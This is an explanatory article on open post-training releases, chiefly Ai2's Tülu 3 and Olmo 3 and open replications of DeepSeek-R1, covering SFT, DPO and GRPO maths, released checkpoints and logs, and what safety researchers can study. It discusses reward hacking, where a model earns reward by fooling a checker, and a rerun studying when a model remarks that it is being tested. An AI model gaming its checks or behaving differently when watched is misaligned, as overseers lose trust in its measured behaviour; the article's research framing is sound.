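# Open post-training releases with intermediate checkpoints and logs, and the safety research built on them

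## How post-training works and what a run leaves behind

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text. The resulting *base model* continues text fluently but has had little training in answering questions or declining requests. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant, or into a reasoning model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Post-training is the shorter phase, but much of the behavior that safety researchers study depends on it, such as whether the model refuses dangerous requests or cheats on tests it could have passed honestly.

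Companies rarely show how they post-train their models. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Tülu 3* that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, had released its post-training data by November 2024. A few groups, including the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, publish their data and code along with training curves and weights saved during training. Outsiders can use these releases to investigate when a model acquired a behaviour and what caused it, which tests on the finished model alone cannot establish.

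### The three usual stages

Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 in three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) kept the same order for the institute's next generation of models. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to $y$ given $x$.

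SFT trains the model to imitate. Its data are prompts paired with example responses, which people or other models write; for Tülu 3, GPT-4o wrote the solutions to the synthetic maths problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the Python programs. The objective, in the form that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives, is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right]$$

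Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs drawn from the dataset $D$, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is everything before that token. Training raises the probability of each token in the example, given the tokens before it. The objective contains no information about which examples are better than others or which sentences within an example are mistakes.

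DPO needs comparisons. Each item of data is a prompt with two responses, one chosen ($y_c$) and one rejected ($y_r$). For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness; the best-rated became the chosen one and a random lower-rated one the rejected. The objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

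The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the weights from the start of the stage. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly a given change in the log-probabilities counts. The quantity in the large brackets grows as the model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one increases relative to the reference model's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method and stressed that it avoids reinforcement learning, since the model generates nothing during training and no separate reward model is needed. Lambert and colleagues also divided each logarithm by the length of its response, because human and model judges tend to prefer longer answers.

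DPO depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it behaves quite differently from SFT on the same text. Ettinger and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that had finished SFT and averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks. More SFT, on responses from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, lowered the average to 64.5. Using DPO instead, with those responses as the chosen half of each pair and responses from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected half, raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. Attributing a behaviour to a piece of training text therefore requires knowing which objective the text was used with.

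RLVR consumes prompts and a means of checking answers, but no example responses. The model writes its own, and a program scores them:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The average is now over responses sampled from the model itself. The verifier $v(x,y)$ returns a fixed reward $\alpha$ if the program accepts the response and 0 otherwise (Lambert and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. This $\beta$ is a different setting from the one in DPO. A verifier for school arithmetic extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the answer key. A verifier for instruction-following might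 count the paragraphs.

In the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) distinguishes preference tuning, where a learned model judges the answers, from RLVR, where a program does. The distinction is less clear in practice. For open-ended chat prompts, Ettinger and colleagues had another language model score the answers from 0 to 1 within the same reinforcement learning stage, and they dropped the KL term. A program checks only what its author thought to check, so a model can earn the reward without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking.

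Some runs skip SFT and DPO and apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model, an approach called *zero RL*. The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised it with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. It appeals to researchers because, without an imitation stage, there is one less possible cause to consider when the model's behaviour changes.

### A worked example of GRPO

The RLVR formula gives the goal and leaves open how to reach it. Lambert and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and most of the open reasoning runs use it or a variant. GRPO needs no second network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and scores each one against the others:

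$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Answer $i$ has reward $r_i$ and *advantage* $A_i$, and the same advantage applies to every token in the answer. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens and a negative one lowers it, while a clipping rule discourages large changes in a single update.

Suppose the model answers a maths problem eight times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two answers are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the standard deviation for $k$ correct answers out of $G$ as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{12}/8$ = 0.433. The advantages are then

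$$\text{correct: } \frac{1-0.25}{0.433}\approx +1.73 \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{0-0.25}{0.433}\approx -0.58$$

Each of the two correct answers gets an upward push three times as strong as the downward push on each of the six wrong ones, and the eight advantages sum to zero. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantages this method produces depend on how the standard deviation is defined. In this example, using $G-1$ instead of $G$ in the definition gives +1.62 for each correct answer and −0.54 for each wrong one.

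If all eight answers are correct, every reward is 1 and so is the mean, which makes every numerator zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong, because every reward and the mean are 0. The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Each advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing about the task from that prompt. In the original version of GRPO, the KL term can still pull the weights back towards the reference model, regardless of whether the answers were right.

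Such wasted groups are common. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time produces eight failures in a row about 66% of the time. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups of eight that are all correct or all wrong at 44%. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of prompts with only correct answers keeps growing during training. Its remedy is to sample extra prompts and discard those whose answers are all correct or all wrong. A reward curve averaged over the remaining prompts therefore no longer shows the model's success rate on the whole set.

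Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of GRPO's update on a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation with the division and to its square without it. Under GRPO, a prompt with one success in eight attempts therefore gets 66% of the weight of a prompt with four, compared with 44% under Dr. GRPO. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the division because it inflates the advantages on questions that are far too hard or far too easy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counters that the change gives less weight to questions with only a few correct answers, which could be a valuable signal.

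GRPO's treatment of rare successes also matters for reward hacking. When only one of eight answers succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, even if it succeeded by fooling the checker.

### What a run can leave behind

A finished run can yield at least eight kinds of material, and each one answers a question that the others leave open.

| Artifact | What it is | A question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
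| Stage checkpoints | The weights at the end of SFT, DPO and RLVR | Which stage introduced the behaviour? |
| Step checkpoints | Weights from part of the way through one stage | When in the stage did the behaviour appear, and what other behaviour changed before it? |
| Training logs | Reward, response length, loss and similar quantities at each step | Did the run jump or stall between two checkpoints? |
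| Rollouts | The full responses that the model wrote during reinforcement learning, with their rewards | What text actually earned the reward? |
| Data in training order | The examples in the sequence in which the model met them | What had the model just trained on when it changed? |
| Code and settings | The training program, the verifier and every hyperparameter | What exactly did the trainer reward and penalize? |
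| Optimizer state | The running averages of past gradients that set the size of the next update | What would this same run have done from step 500 with one thing changed? |
| Repeat runs | The same recipe with other random seeds | Would the behaviour appear again, or was it luck? |

Training logs are the easiest of these to publish and the easiest to overinterpret. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A reader with only the reward curve would have called that run a success. Finding out why reward and accuracy diverged requires reading the training rollouts. A researcher with a step checkpoint can sample new answers, but those are not the answers that produced the updates, and a small sample may well miss a trick that appeared in only one of several thousand rollouts.

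Publishing code is useful because papers omit or bury details that change the outcome. Lambert and colleagues subtracted 10 from the reward of any response that hit the length limit without finishing, a penalty as large as the reward for a correct answer. They also traced a gap in the quality of their SFT models to a widely used software library, which weighted tokens equally in a whole batch but weighted examples equally when it split the batch into parts. They fixed this by summing the loss over tokens, so their actual SFT objective lacks the $1/|y|$ in the formula above.

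Optimizer state takes a lot of storage and has a narrow use. Training can restart from saved weights without it, but the optimizer then has to rebuild its averages, and this could change the first steps after the restart in ways that might be mistaken for the effect of the experimenter's change. Repeat runs take the most compute, since each one needs as much as the original. They matter more when the effect being studied is small. Lambert and colleagues ran SFT on their 70-billion-parameter model with three seeds and got benchmark averages of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. DPO then added 3.6 points to the best of the three, not much more than the 2.6-point spread between seeds. At 8 billion parameters, all five seeds scored between 59.8 and 60.1. These are averages over many benchmarks. Safety studies usually measure a single narrow behaviour, which could vary more.

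### Open weights and fully open releases

An *open-weights* model is one whose final weights anyone can download. Outsiders can run the model, examine its internals or train it further, but they cannot find out how it was made from the weights alone. A *fully open* release adds the training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues call the whole sequence the "model flow" and argue that developers should publish all of it. Alibaba, for example, released the weights of Qwen 3 32B but not its base model, so outsiders cannot make even a simple comparison of the model before and after post-training.

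Tülu 3 falls in between. Its post-training is public from SFT onwards, but its base model, Meta's Llama 3.1, is open-weights only. This gap matters for studies of reinforcement learning because the base model's pretraining data may have included the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues warn that such contamination can make false rewards look as effective as true ones, so they built their own zero RL models on a base model with public data. Even a release labelled "fully open" can lack some of the eight items in the table, such as the optimizer state or a second seed.

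A before-and-after comparison can miss a behaviour that rises and then falls, because it records only the net change. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model scored 45.8 after SFT, 48.6 after DPO and 46.2 at the end, a net gain of only 0.4 points. The fall after DPO may be partly noise, since a separate 1,000-step reinforcement learning run from the DPO stage scored 50.2, on a single evaluation. A behaviour can also rise and fall within a stage, and checkpoints saved only at the end of each stage would miss it. The "after" model may also come from before the end of the run. Lambert and colleagues released reinforcement learning checkpoints from before the last step, having picked the 8-billion-parameter one for its benchmark scores, so whatever their models began to do later in those runs is absent from the released weights.

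## What the Allen Institute's releases contain

Tülu 3 came out in November 2024, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has reused much of it in later models. Lambert and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at 8B, 70B and 405B parameters and published the weights for each size after SFT, DPO and RLVR. They also published their 8B reward model, which supplied the starting weights for the network that PPO trains to predict reward. The released code trains models (Open Instruct), evaluates them (OLMES), generates preference data and removes benchmark questions from training sets.

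The Allen Institute picked skills where open models lagged, then gathered prompts for them from public datasets and had language models write more. Many of the synthetic prompts are "persona" prompts, which the model writes from the viewpoint of an invented person so that the problems don't all sound alike. The full SFT mix is available, and the persona problems in maths, Python and instruction-following are also available as separate sets, so a researcher can remove one set and retrain.

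The preference data are harder to reuse. Lambert and colleagues compared responses from their own SFT models with responses from other models and published a separate mix for each model size. Anyone who changes the SFT stage and then runs DPO on the published pairs trains partly on responses from the original SFT model. The effect may be small, but anyone who wants a clean test of the SFT change has to decide whether to regenerate the pairs.

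RLVR uses three sets of prompts, none of which concerns safety: school arithmetic from the GSM8K benchmark, competition problems from MATH, and instructions with constraints that a program can check. The safety prompts are in the SFT mix and come from three public datasets. CoCoNot contains requests that a model should decline or qualify, many of them harmless. WildGuardMix combines harmful and harmless prompts, and WildJailbreak adds attempts to trick a model out of refusing. Lambert and colleagues also set aside benchmarks that they did not look at during development for every skill except safety, so their results cannot show how far they had tuned the recipe to their own safety tests.

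The three sets of weights per model show only coarsely how performance changed during training. The 405B model scored 63.4 on MATH after SFT, 59.9 after DPO and 67.3 after RLVR. RLVR more than reversed the drop after DPO, but the three checkpoints don't show when during RLVR the score recovered.

Tülu 3.1 changed only the reinforcement learning stage of the 8B model, replacing PPO with GRPO. Ai2 then applied the recipe to base models with public pretraining data. According to its *OLMo 2* page, Ai2 used Tülu 3.1 to post-train the 32B OLMo 2 model. Ai2 also released intermediate reinforcement learning checkpoints for a 1B OLMo 2 model.

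### The branches of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, with 7B and 32B models. Ettinger and colleagues trained three branches. Think models write out long reasoning before they answer. Instruct models answer directly and can call external tools such as a search engine. RL-Zero models come from the zero RL runs and exist only at 7B. Olmo 3.1, released in December, added a 32B Instruct model and a longer reinforcement learning run for the 32B Think model.

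Ettinger and colleagues started Instruct SFT from the Think SFT weights rather than from the base model, because this "warm start" raised an intermediate 7B model's average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. The answers stayed short and showed no trace of the reasoning format. Comparing the base model with the Instruct SFT model therefore measures the effect of both rounds of SFT, including tens of billions of tokens of reasoning traces. To measure the effect of the chat data alone, a researcher can compare the Think SFT and Instruct SFT models.

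It is easy to miss which weights Instruct SFT starts from. One outside team ran the published Instruct SFT script on the 7B base model and got a lower score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, than the paper reports. Starting from the wrong weights could explain the gap, although the team had also modified the code to run without Beaker, Ai2's job scheduler. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* does little to clarify the starting point, because its family tree names only the 32B base model as an ancestor.

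Ettinger and colleagues made the 32B Think SFT model by training two versions with different learning rates and averaging their weights. Step checkpoints from either run would therefore lead to a slightly different model from the released one, which went on to DPO. The paper lists a single learning rate for the 7B model.

An RL-Zero run starts from a base model that has already been trained on many worked solutions. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the last part of pretraining, which the paper calls midtraining, to prepare the model for post-training. When they compared two early base models, the one with too little reasoning data never learned to write longer answers during reinforcement learning. If an RL-Zero model starts checking its own work halfway through a run, this behavior may have come from midtraining, and reinforcement learning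 may only have made it more frequent. Researchers can check the public midtraining data for examples.

RL-Zero has five versions: maths, code, instruction-following, general chat and a mix of all four. Ettinger and colleagues removed overlaps with pretraining and benchmark data from the prompts, so that leaked questions would not distort the measured effect of reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3.1 they reran the maths and code versions, raising the maximum response length from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens and counting responses that hit the limit in training instead of masking them out. The new maths run improved more slowly at first but ended higher. The old and new maths runs are useful for studying those settings, but they cannot be treated as two seeds of one recipe.

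### The Dolci datasets

Ai2 calls the post-training data of Olmo 3 Dolci. Each stage of each branch has its own dataset, and the paper breaks each one down by source. Adding up the prompts from CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak shows where the safety training happens.

| Dataset | Prompts | From the three safety sources | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think SFT (7B) | 2,268,468 | 89,642 | 4.0% |
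| Think DPO (32B) | 200,000 | 11,881 | 5.9% |
| Think RL | 104,869 | none listed | – |
| Instruct SFT | 2,152,112 | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Instruct DPO | 259,922 | 26,671 | 10.3% |
| Instruct RL | 171,950 | none listed | – |

For Think SFT, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning and answers for the safety and chat prompts, while Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated most of those for maths, code and instruction-following. A Think model's way of refusing is therefore an imitation of DeepSeek-R1's. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out responses with unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition, mentions of other developers, large amounts of Chinese text or Chinese political values. Before training the 32B model, they removed additional responses in which the model called itself by another model's name, along with prompts the model could not fulfil, such as requests for images. These edits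 could in principle cause a difference between the 7B and 32B Think models, though they affected well under 1% of the data.

The DPO pairs for Think always prefer Qwen3 32B's response to Qwen3 0.6B's, even on the nearly 12,000 safety prompts, and the pipeline has no step that checks which response is safer. The larger model's response is probably safer in most cases, but where the small model refused a dangerous request and the large one complied, DPO would have pushed Think towards compliance. Since the pairs are public, someone could count how often this happened.

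For Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues added pairs that GPT-4.1 had ranked. Their first attempt used stronger models to write the candidate responses and averaged 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from the old OLMo 2 preference data. They suspect that the responses were all too good to differ in any useful way. Always including responses from weak models, and always using the worst response as the rejected one, raised the average to 57.4. Combining these pairs with the large-versus-small pairs raised it to 60.4. In the chat data, they also dropped pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens, to keep the model from learning to be wordy.

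The Think RL data contain 30,186 maths problems, the same number of instruction-following prompts, 23,110 coding problems and 21,387 chat prompts. They have no safety category, even though the 32B Think model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 during the extended run. A third of the chat prompts come from the Tülu 3 SFT mix, which has safety subsets, so some prompts labelled as chat may call for a refusal, which readers can check in the public data.

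Ettinger and colleagues also removed easy prompts. They sampled eight answers to each prompt from the 7B DPO model and dropped the prompt if six or more were correct. To save time, they reused the filtered set for the 32B model, so its training prompts were selected for being difficult for a smaller model.

The checkers vary in quality. Maths has an answer key, but about half of the coding problems rely on tests that a language model wrote. The team kept such a problem if its reference solution, also model-written, passed more than 80% of the tests, and then deleted the tests it failed, so a wrong solution that passed most of its tests would survive. Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning switched off, judges the chat responses. Its published prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and detail as criteria, but not harmlessness.

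### How OlmoRL trains

OlmoRL is Ai2's version of GRPO together with the software that runs it. Writing $w_{i,t}$ for the ratio between a token's probability under the current weights and its probability under the weights from before the update, the objective for a group of $G$ answers is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t} c_{i,t}\,\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.272)\,A_i\big)$$

The sum covers every token $t$ of every answer $i$, $N$ is the number of tokens in the whole group, and $A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25, whereas the original GRPO would give 1.73 and −0.58. Dividing by $N$ gives every token equal weight, regardless of the length of its answer.

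The clipping limits, 0.8 and 1.272, leave more room for a token's probability to rise than to fall. If a token has a probability of 10%, the objective stops rewarding increases at 12.72% when the token is in a good answer, and stops rewarding decreases at 8% when it is in a bad one. The extra room makes it easier for rare choices to become common.

The factor $c_{i,t}$ corrects for a mismatch between the program that generates the answers (vLLM) and the one that does the training, which compute slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical weights. The factor is the token's probability in the training program divided by its probability in vLLM, capped at 2 to keep a single token with a large ratio from dominating the update. The 32B Think and RL-Zero runs used this correction, but the earlier 7B Think run did not, so the two Think models differ in algorithm as well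 as size.

| Run | Steps | Prompts per step | Answers per step | Longest answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 1,400 | 64 | 512 | 32,768 |
| 32B Think | 750, later extended to 2,300 | 128 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 7B Instruct | 450 | 64 | 512 | 8,192 |
| 7B RL-Zero (maths) | 2,000 | 32 | 256 | 16,384 |

The number of answers a model learns from per step therefore differs between runs. By step 400, the 32B Think model had learned from about 410,000 answers and the RL-Zero maths model from about 102,000. When plotting several runs on one axis, it is better to convert steps to answers or tokens first.

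Generating answers takes far longer than learning from them, so OlmoRL does both at once. One group of GPUs generates answers continuously while another updates the weights. When new weights are ready, the generating GPUs switch to them mid-answer. This made generation up to four times faster without hurting accuracy, but parts of a long answer may come from different versions of the model. In most of the runs, the generators could also lag up to eight steps behind. Sampling from the checkpoint saved at step 500 therefore only approximates the answers used for update 500.

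As in *DAPO*, the software also replaces prompts on which all eight answers earn the same reward. In a test on the RL-Zero maths run, this kept the batch size constant and made the loss much less noisy. It also makes the order of the data depend on which answers finish first, so running the same code on the same prompts again would produce a different sequence of updates. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the 7B Think run on their newer software and report similar performance. That is reassuring about benchmark scores, but it is an open question whether a rarer behaviour would appear at the same step in both runs.

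They suggest that training on a mix of domains may prevent some reward hacking. When they trained on instruction-following alone, scores rose on IFEval, which tests checkable instructions, but fell on AlpacaEval, which measures the quality of chat answers. With the full mix of domains, IFEval rose about as much and AlpacaEval held steady. The mixed run earned less reward during training in each domain it shared with the single-domain runs, yet its benchmark results were as good or better. These results fit that explanation, but they would also fit ordinary overfitting to a narrow set of prompts. Separating the two would require reading the answers.

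### Finding and loading the step checkpoints

Ai2 publishes its models on Hugging Face, a website that stores each model in a repository with a version history. Extra checkpoints sit in the same repository as named branches, which the site calls revisions. The default branch, `main`, holds the final weights, and Ai2's naming pattern for post-training checkpoints is `step_XXXX`. A few lines of Python list the available steps and load one:

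```python
from huggingface_hub import list_repo_refs
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

repo = "allenai/Olmo-3-7B-Instruct"
names = [ref.name for ref in list_repo_refs(repo).branches]
steps = sorted((n for n in names if n.startswith("step_")),
               key=lambda n: int(n.split("_")[1]))
print(steps)

model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(repo, revision="step_300")
```

Listing the available checkpoints should come first, because the model cards are not a reliable guide to what exists. Ai2's example for the 7B Instruct model is `step_300`, which makes sense for a reinforcement learning run of 450 steps. Its example for the 32B Instruct SFT model is `step_1375`, which looks too high. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32B SFT models on 4 million tokens per step, and the Instruct SFT data come to about 3.4 billion tokens over two passes. If the 32B model saw the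 same data, its SFT stage ended after roughly 850 steps. Step 1375 would fit the 7B Think reinforcement learning run, which lasted 1,400 steps, so the example may have been copied from another card.

OLMo 2 had a similar problem. The card for the 1B SFT model included instructions for loading `step_200`, but they produced an error because the intermediate checkpoints belonged to the reinforcement learning model, which was in a different repository.

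In its collection of Olmo 3 post-training material, Ai2 describes the RL-Zero models as having intermediate checkpoints for each domain. But the card for the Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero maths model does not mention them, and suggests starting further training from either the final weights or the base model. The card also lists the coding dataset as the training data, even though this is a maths model.

The cards don't list the spacing between checkpoints, which determines which studies are possible. The RL-Zero maths model made most of its gains in the first couple of hundred of its 2,000 steps and improved slowly after that, so checkpoints every 500 steps would miss nearly all of the fast improvement. For the 32B Think model, the final weights of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 come from steps 750 and 2,300 of the same run, so researchers have at least those two points regardless of what else is in the repository.

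### How complete the release is

Ettinger and colleagues describe the release as including every stage, checkpoint and data point needed to build the models. In a launch post on the blog Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, a member of the Olmo team, wrote that training logs and intermediate checkpoints were available on the day, with some additions to follow. An outside reviewer, the European Open Source AI Index, lists public fine-tuning data, base and final weights, and training code for Olmo 3.1 32B Think. Set against the eight kinds of material that a run can leave behind, the release looks like this:

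| Material | What Ai2 provides for Olmo 3 |
|---|---|
| Stage checkpoints | SFT, DPO and final weights for Think and Instruct, at 7B and 32B |
| Step checkpoints | Described for 7B Instruct and the 7B RL-Zero runs; doubtful example for 32B Instruct SFT |
| Training logs | Links for 7B Think, Instruct and RL-Zero, and for 32B Think and Instruct |
| Rollouts | Not on the paper's list of released artifacts |
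| Data in training order | All datasets; the order is recoverable for SFT but not for reinforcement learning |
| Code and settings | OLMo-core for SFT, Open Instruct for DPO and reinforcement learning |
| Optimizer state | Not on the list |
| Repeat runs | Not on the list |

The front page of the Olmo 3 paper links to the logs. Ai2 still describes them as "coming soon" on the card for the Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero maths model, but that card is out of date. The paper also plots the main curves for the 7B Think run, including the reward from each checker, the response length and the drift away from the starting model.

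The missing rollouts are the most serious gap for safety research, since only rollouts show which answers earned the reward. Logs of this kind sometimes include a small sample of the model's answers, so they are the first place to look. The extended 32B Think run used about 2.4 million answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens, or over 20 billion tokens in total. Ai2 has published 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text for pretraining, so size alone would not rule out releasing the rollouts.

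"Every checkpoint" is also an exaggeration if it includes the runs that Ettinger and colleagues tried and rejected. They trained the 32B Think SFT stage at four learning rates, varied both the learning rate and the amount of data for DPO, and ran Instruct reinforcement learning from two different DPO models. They chose among the results by benchmark average and by "vibe tests", in which people asked the model questions and read its answers, and they released the models they chose. Some of the others would be scientifically valuable. In one experiment, they ran reinforcement learning on the 7B Think SFT model without DPO, and after 1,000 steps it averaged 71.9, compared with 74.1 for the version with DPO. Weights from that run would let safety researchers separate the effect of DPO from that of reinforcement learning, but they are not on the list of released models.

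### Outside reruns and later models

Because the data and code are public, other groups can fill some of these gaps. OpenEuroLLM, a collaboration of European companies and research institutions, reran both 7B SFT recipes and posted the intermediate weights on Hugging Face. *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* has 20 checkpoints, starting at steps 500, 1,000 and 2,000. Later checkpoints are further apart because the model is expected to change most early in training. *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints* has four, at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 3,252, from a run that starts at step 42,856 of the Think rerun, as Ai2's recipe requires. Both repositories store each checkpoint in a folder instead of a branch, so loading one requires `subfolder="step500"`, for example, instead of the `revision` argument used for Ai2's models.

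OpenEuroLLM compared its Think rerun with Ai2's official model by having a language model judge their answers to two sets of chat prompts, and found that the two matched. This check is sensible but loose for safety work, because two models can be equally good at chat and still differ in how often they refuse borderline requests. Researchers who use these checkpoints should measure the behaviour they are studying in both the last rerun checkpoint and Ai2's official SFT model before relying on the rerun's earlier checkpoints.

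A second rerun, cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, covers a much shorter stretch in more detail. The group repeated the first 100 steps of 32B Think SFT, less than 1% of the stage at 4 million tokens a step, using Ai2's prepared data in the original order. They saved the weights at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 to find out when the model starts to remark that it is being tested. Two groups have now rerun Ai2's SFT, which suggests that Ai2's own SFT checkpoints were too few or too late for their purposes.

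In a third project, an outside group trained Ai2's 7B Think model for 1,850 more steps on the original reinforcement learning data. The result, *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, is not an Ai2 release despite its name. Ai2's own Olmo 3.1 models are the 32B Think, the 32B Instruct and the two 7B RL-Zero reruns. The group needed a control for a separate experiment with logic puzzles, so it kept the data and recipe unchanged and matched the total number of steps. The model can also be used to study the effect of longer training at 7B, though the additional training did not run on Ai2's machines.

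Ai2's newer releases are less useful for studying post-training steps. The *olmo hybrid* collection contains a 7B base model, Think SFT and Instruct SFT models, an Instruct DPO model and the Think SFT data. Researchers can use it to compare stages up to DPO, but Olmo 3 is still better for studying reinforcement learning. Olmicro has 1,707 checkpoints, far more than any of the post-training releases, but they are all of base models.

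## What the open replications of DeepSeek-R1 contain

DeepSeek (2025) released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January, with a technical report and six smaller "distilled" models trained by SFT on R1's answers. The announcement called the model fully open-source, and its MIT licence lets anyone train other models on R1's outputs. But the release lacked much of what the Allen Institute publishes with its models. The *DeepSeek R1* page of the OSAI Index, the European index that also rated Olmo 3.1, lists the post-training data as undocumented and the repository as containing no training code.

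DeepSeek's report covers two models, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with zero RL on a 671-billion-parameter base model. For R1, it started with SFT on a small set of carefully written examples, then added more RL and filtering. R1-Zero attracted the most scientific interest because it began to reflect on and check its own work during training, which the report called an "aha moment". Outsiders could download the finished weights, but they couldn't see the training run that produced this behaviour or tell whether the behaviour required such a large model. Four projects soon tried to provide different parts of this missing information.

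### TinyZero

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the R1-Zero method on two toy tasks, multiplication and a number game called Countdown. In Countdown, the model has to combine a few given whole numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. Solutions can be hard to find but are easy to check. It is also easy to see when a model is searching, because it writes out combinations and rejects the ones that miss the target.

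The scoring script looks for an equation inside a pair of answer tags, checks that it uses each of the given numbers exactly once, and calculates the result. Suppose the numbers are 6, 7 and 25 and the target is 67:

| Final answer | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 7 + 25 | 1 | Uses each number once and equals 67 |
| 6 + 7 + 25 | 0.1 | Uses the right numbers but equals 38 |
| 60 + 7 | 0.1 | Equals 67 but uses a number that was not given |
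| No equation in the tags | 0 | Nothing to check |

The 0.1 is a small reward for putting an answer in the right place. If the average reward in a run climbs from 0 to 0.1 and stays there, the model may have learned only the format. The script also scores only the final equation, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful search. Other researchers later built a reward-hacking test, Countdown-Code, on the same game.

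Pan and colleagues trained base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They found that the 3B model learned to search and to check its own results without any examples to imitate, while the 0.5B model failed to learn to reason. The README doesn't list how often the 3B model already did these things before training, so it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour was new. It includes a script for repeating the experiment on the 3B Instruct model, which has already been post-trained.

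The repository contains the training code and a script that prepares the Countdown data, but no links to trained weights. It links to a "full experiment log" on Weights & Biases, a website where developers record training runs. The README doesn't specify whether the log includes sample answers as well as curves. Pan and colleagues say a run costs under $30, so anyone who needs intermediate checkpoints can repeat the training and save them.

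### SimpleRL-Zoo

The SimpleRL project began as a blog post on 25 January by Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), a group centred on the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They had done many of the experiments before R1 came out. They applied PPO to one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using about 8,000 maths problems. In March they switched to GRPO for *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They trained ten base models this time because they suspected that the Qwen models used in most replications were unusual.

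The deliberately simple recipe gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, with a small KL penalty. Each step uses 1,024 problems and eight answers per problem, with each answer up to 8,192 tokens long. The problems come from GSM8K and MATH and are sorted by difficulty into three sets of about 8,000. A run of roughly 100 steps goes through its set about 13 times and learns from about 819,000 answers. Ai2's RL-Zero maths run used fewer answers, 512,000, over 2,000 steps.

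All ten models improved. The scores below are averages over six maths benchmarks.

| Base model | Training set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Easy | 5.3 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Easy | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | Easy | 11.3 | 29.2 |
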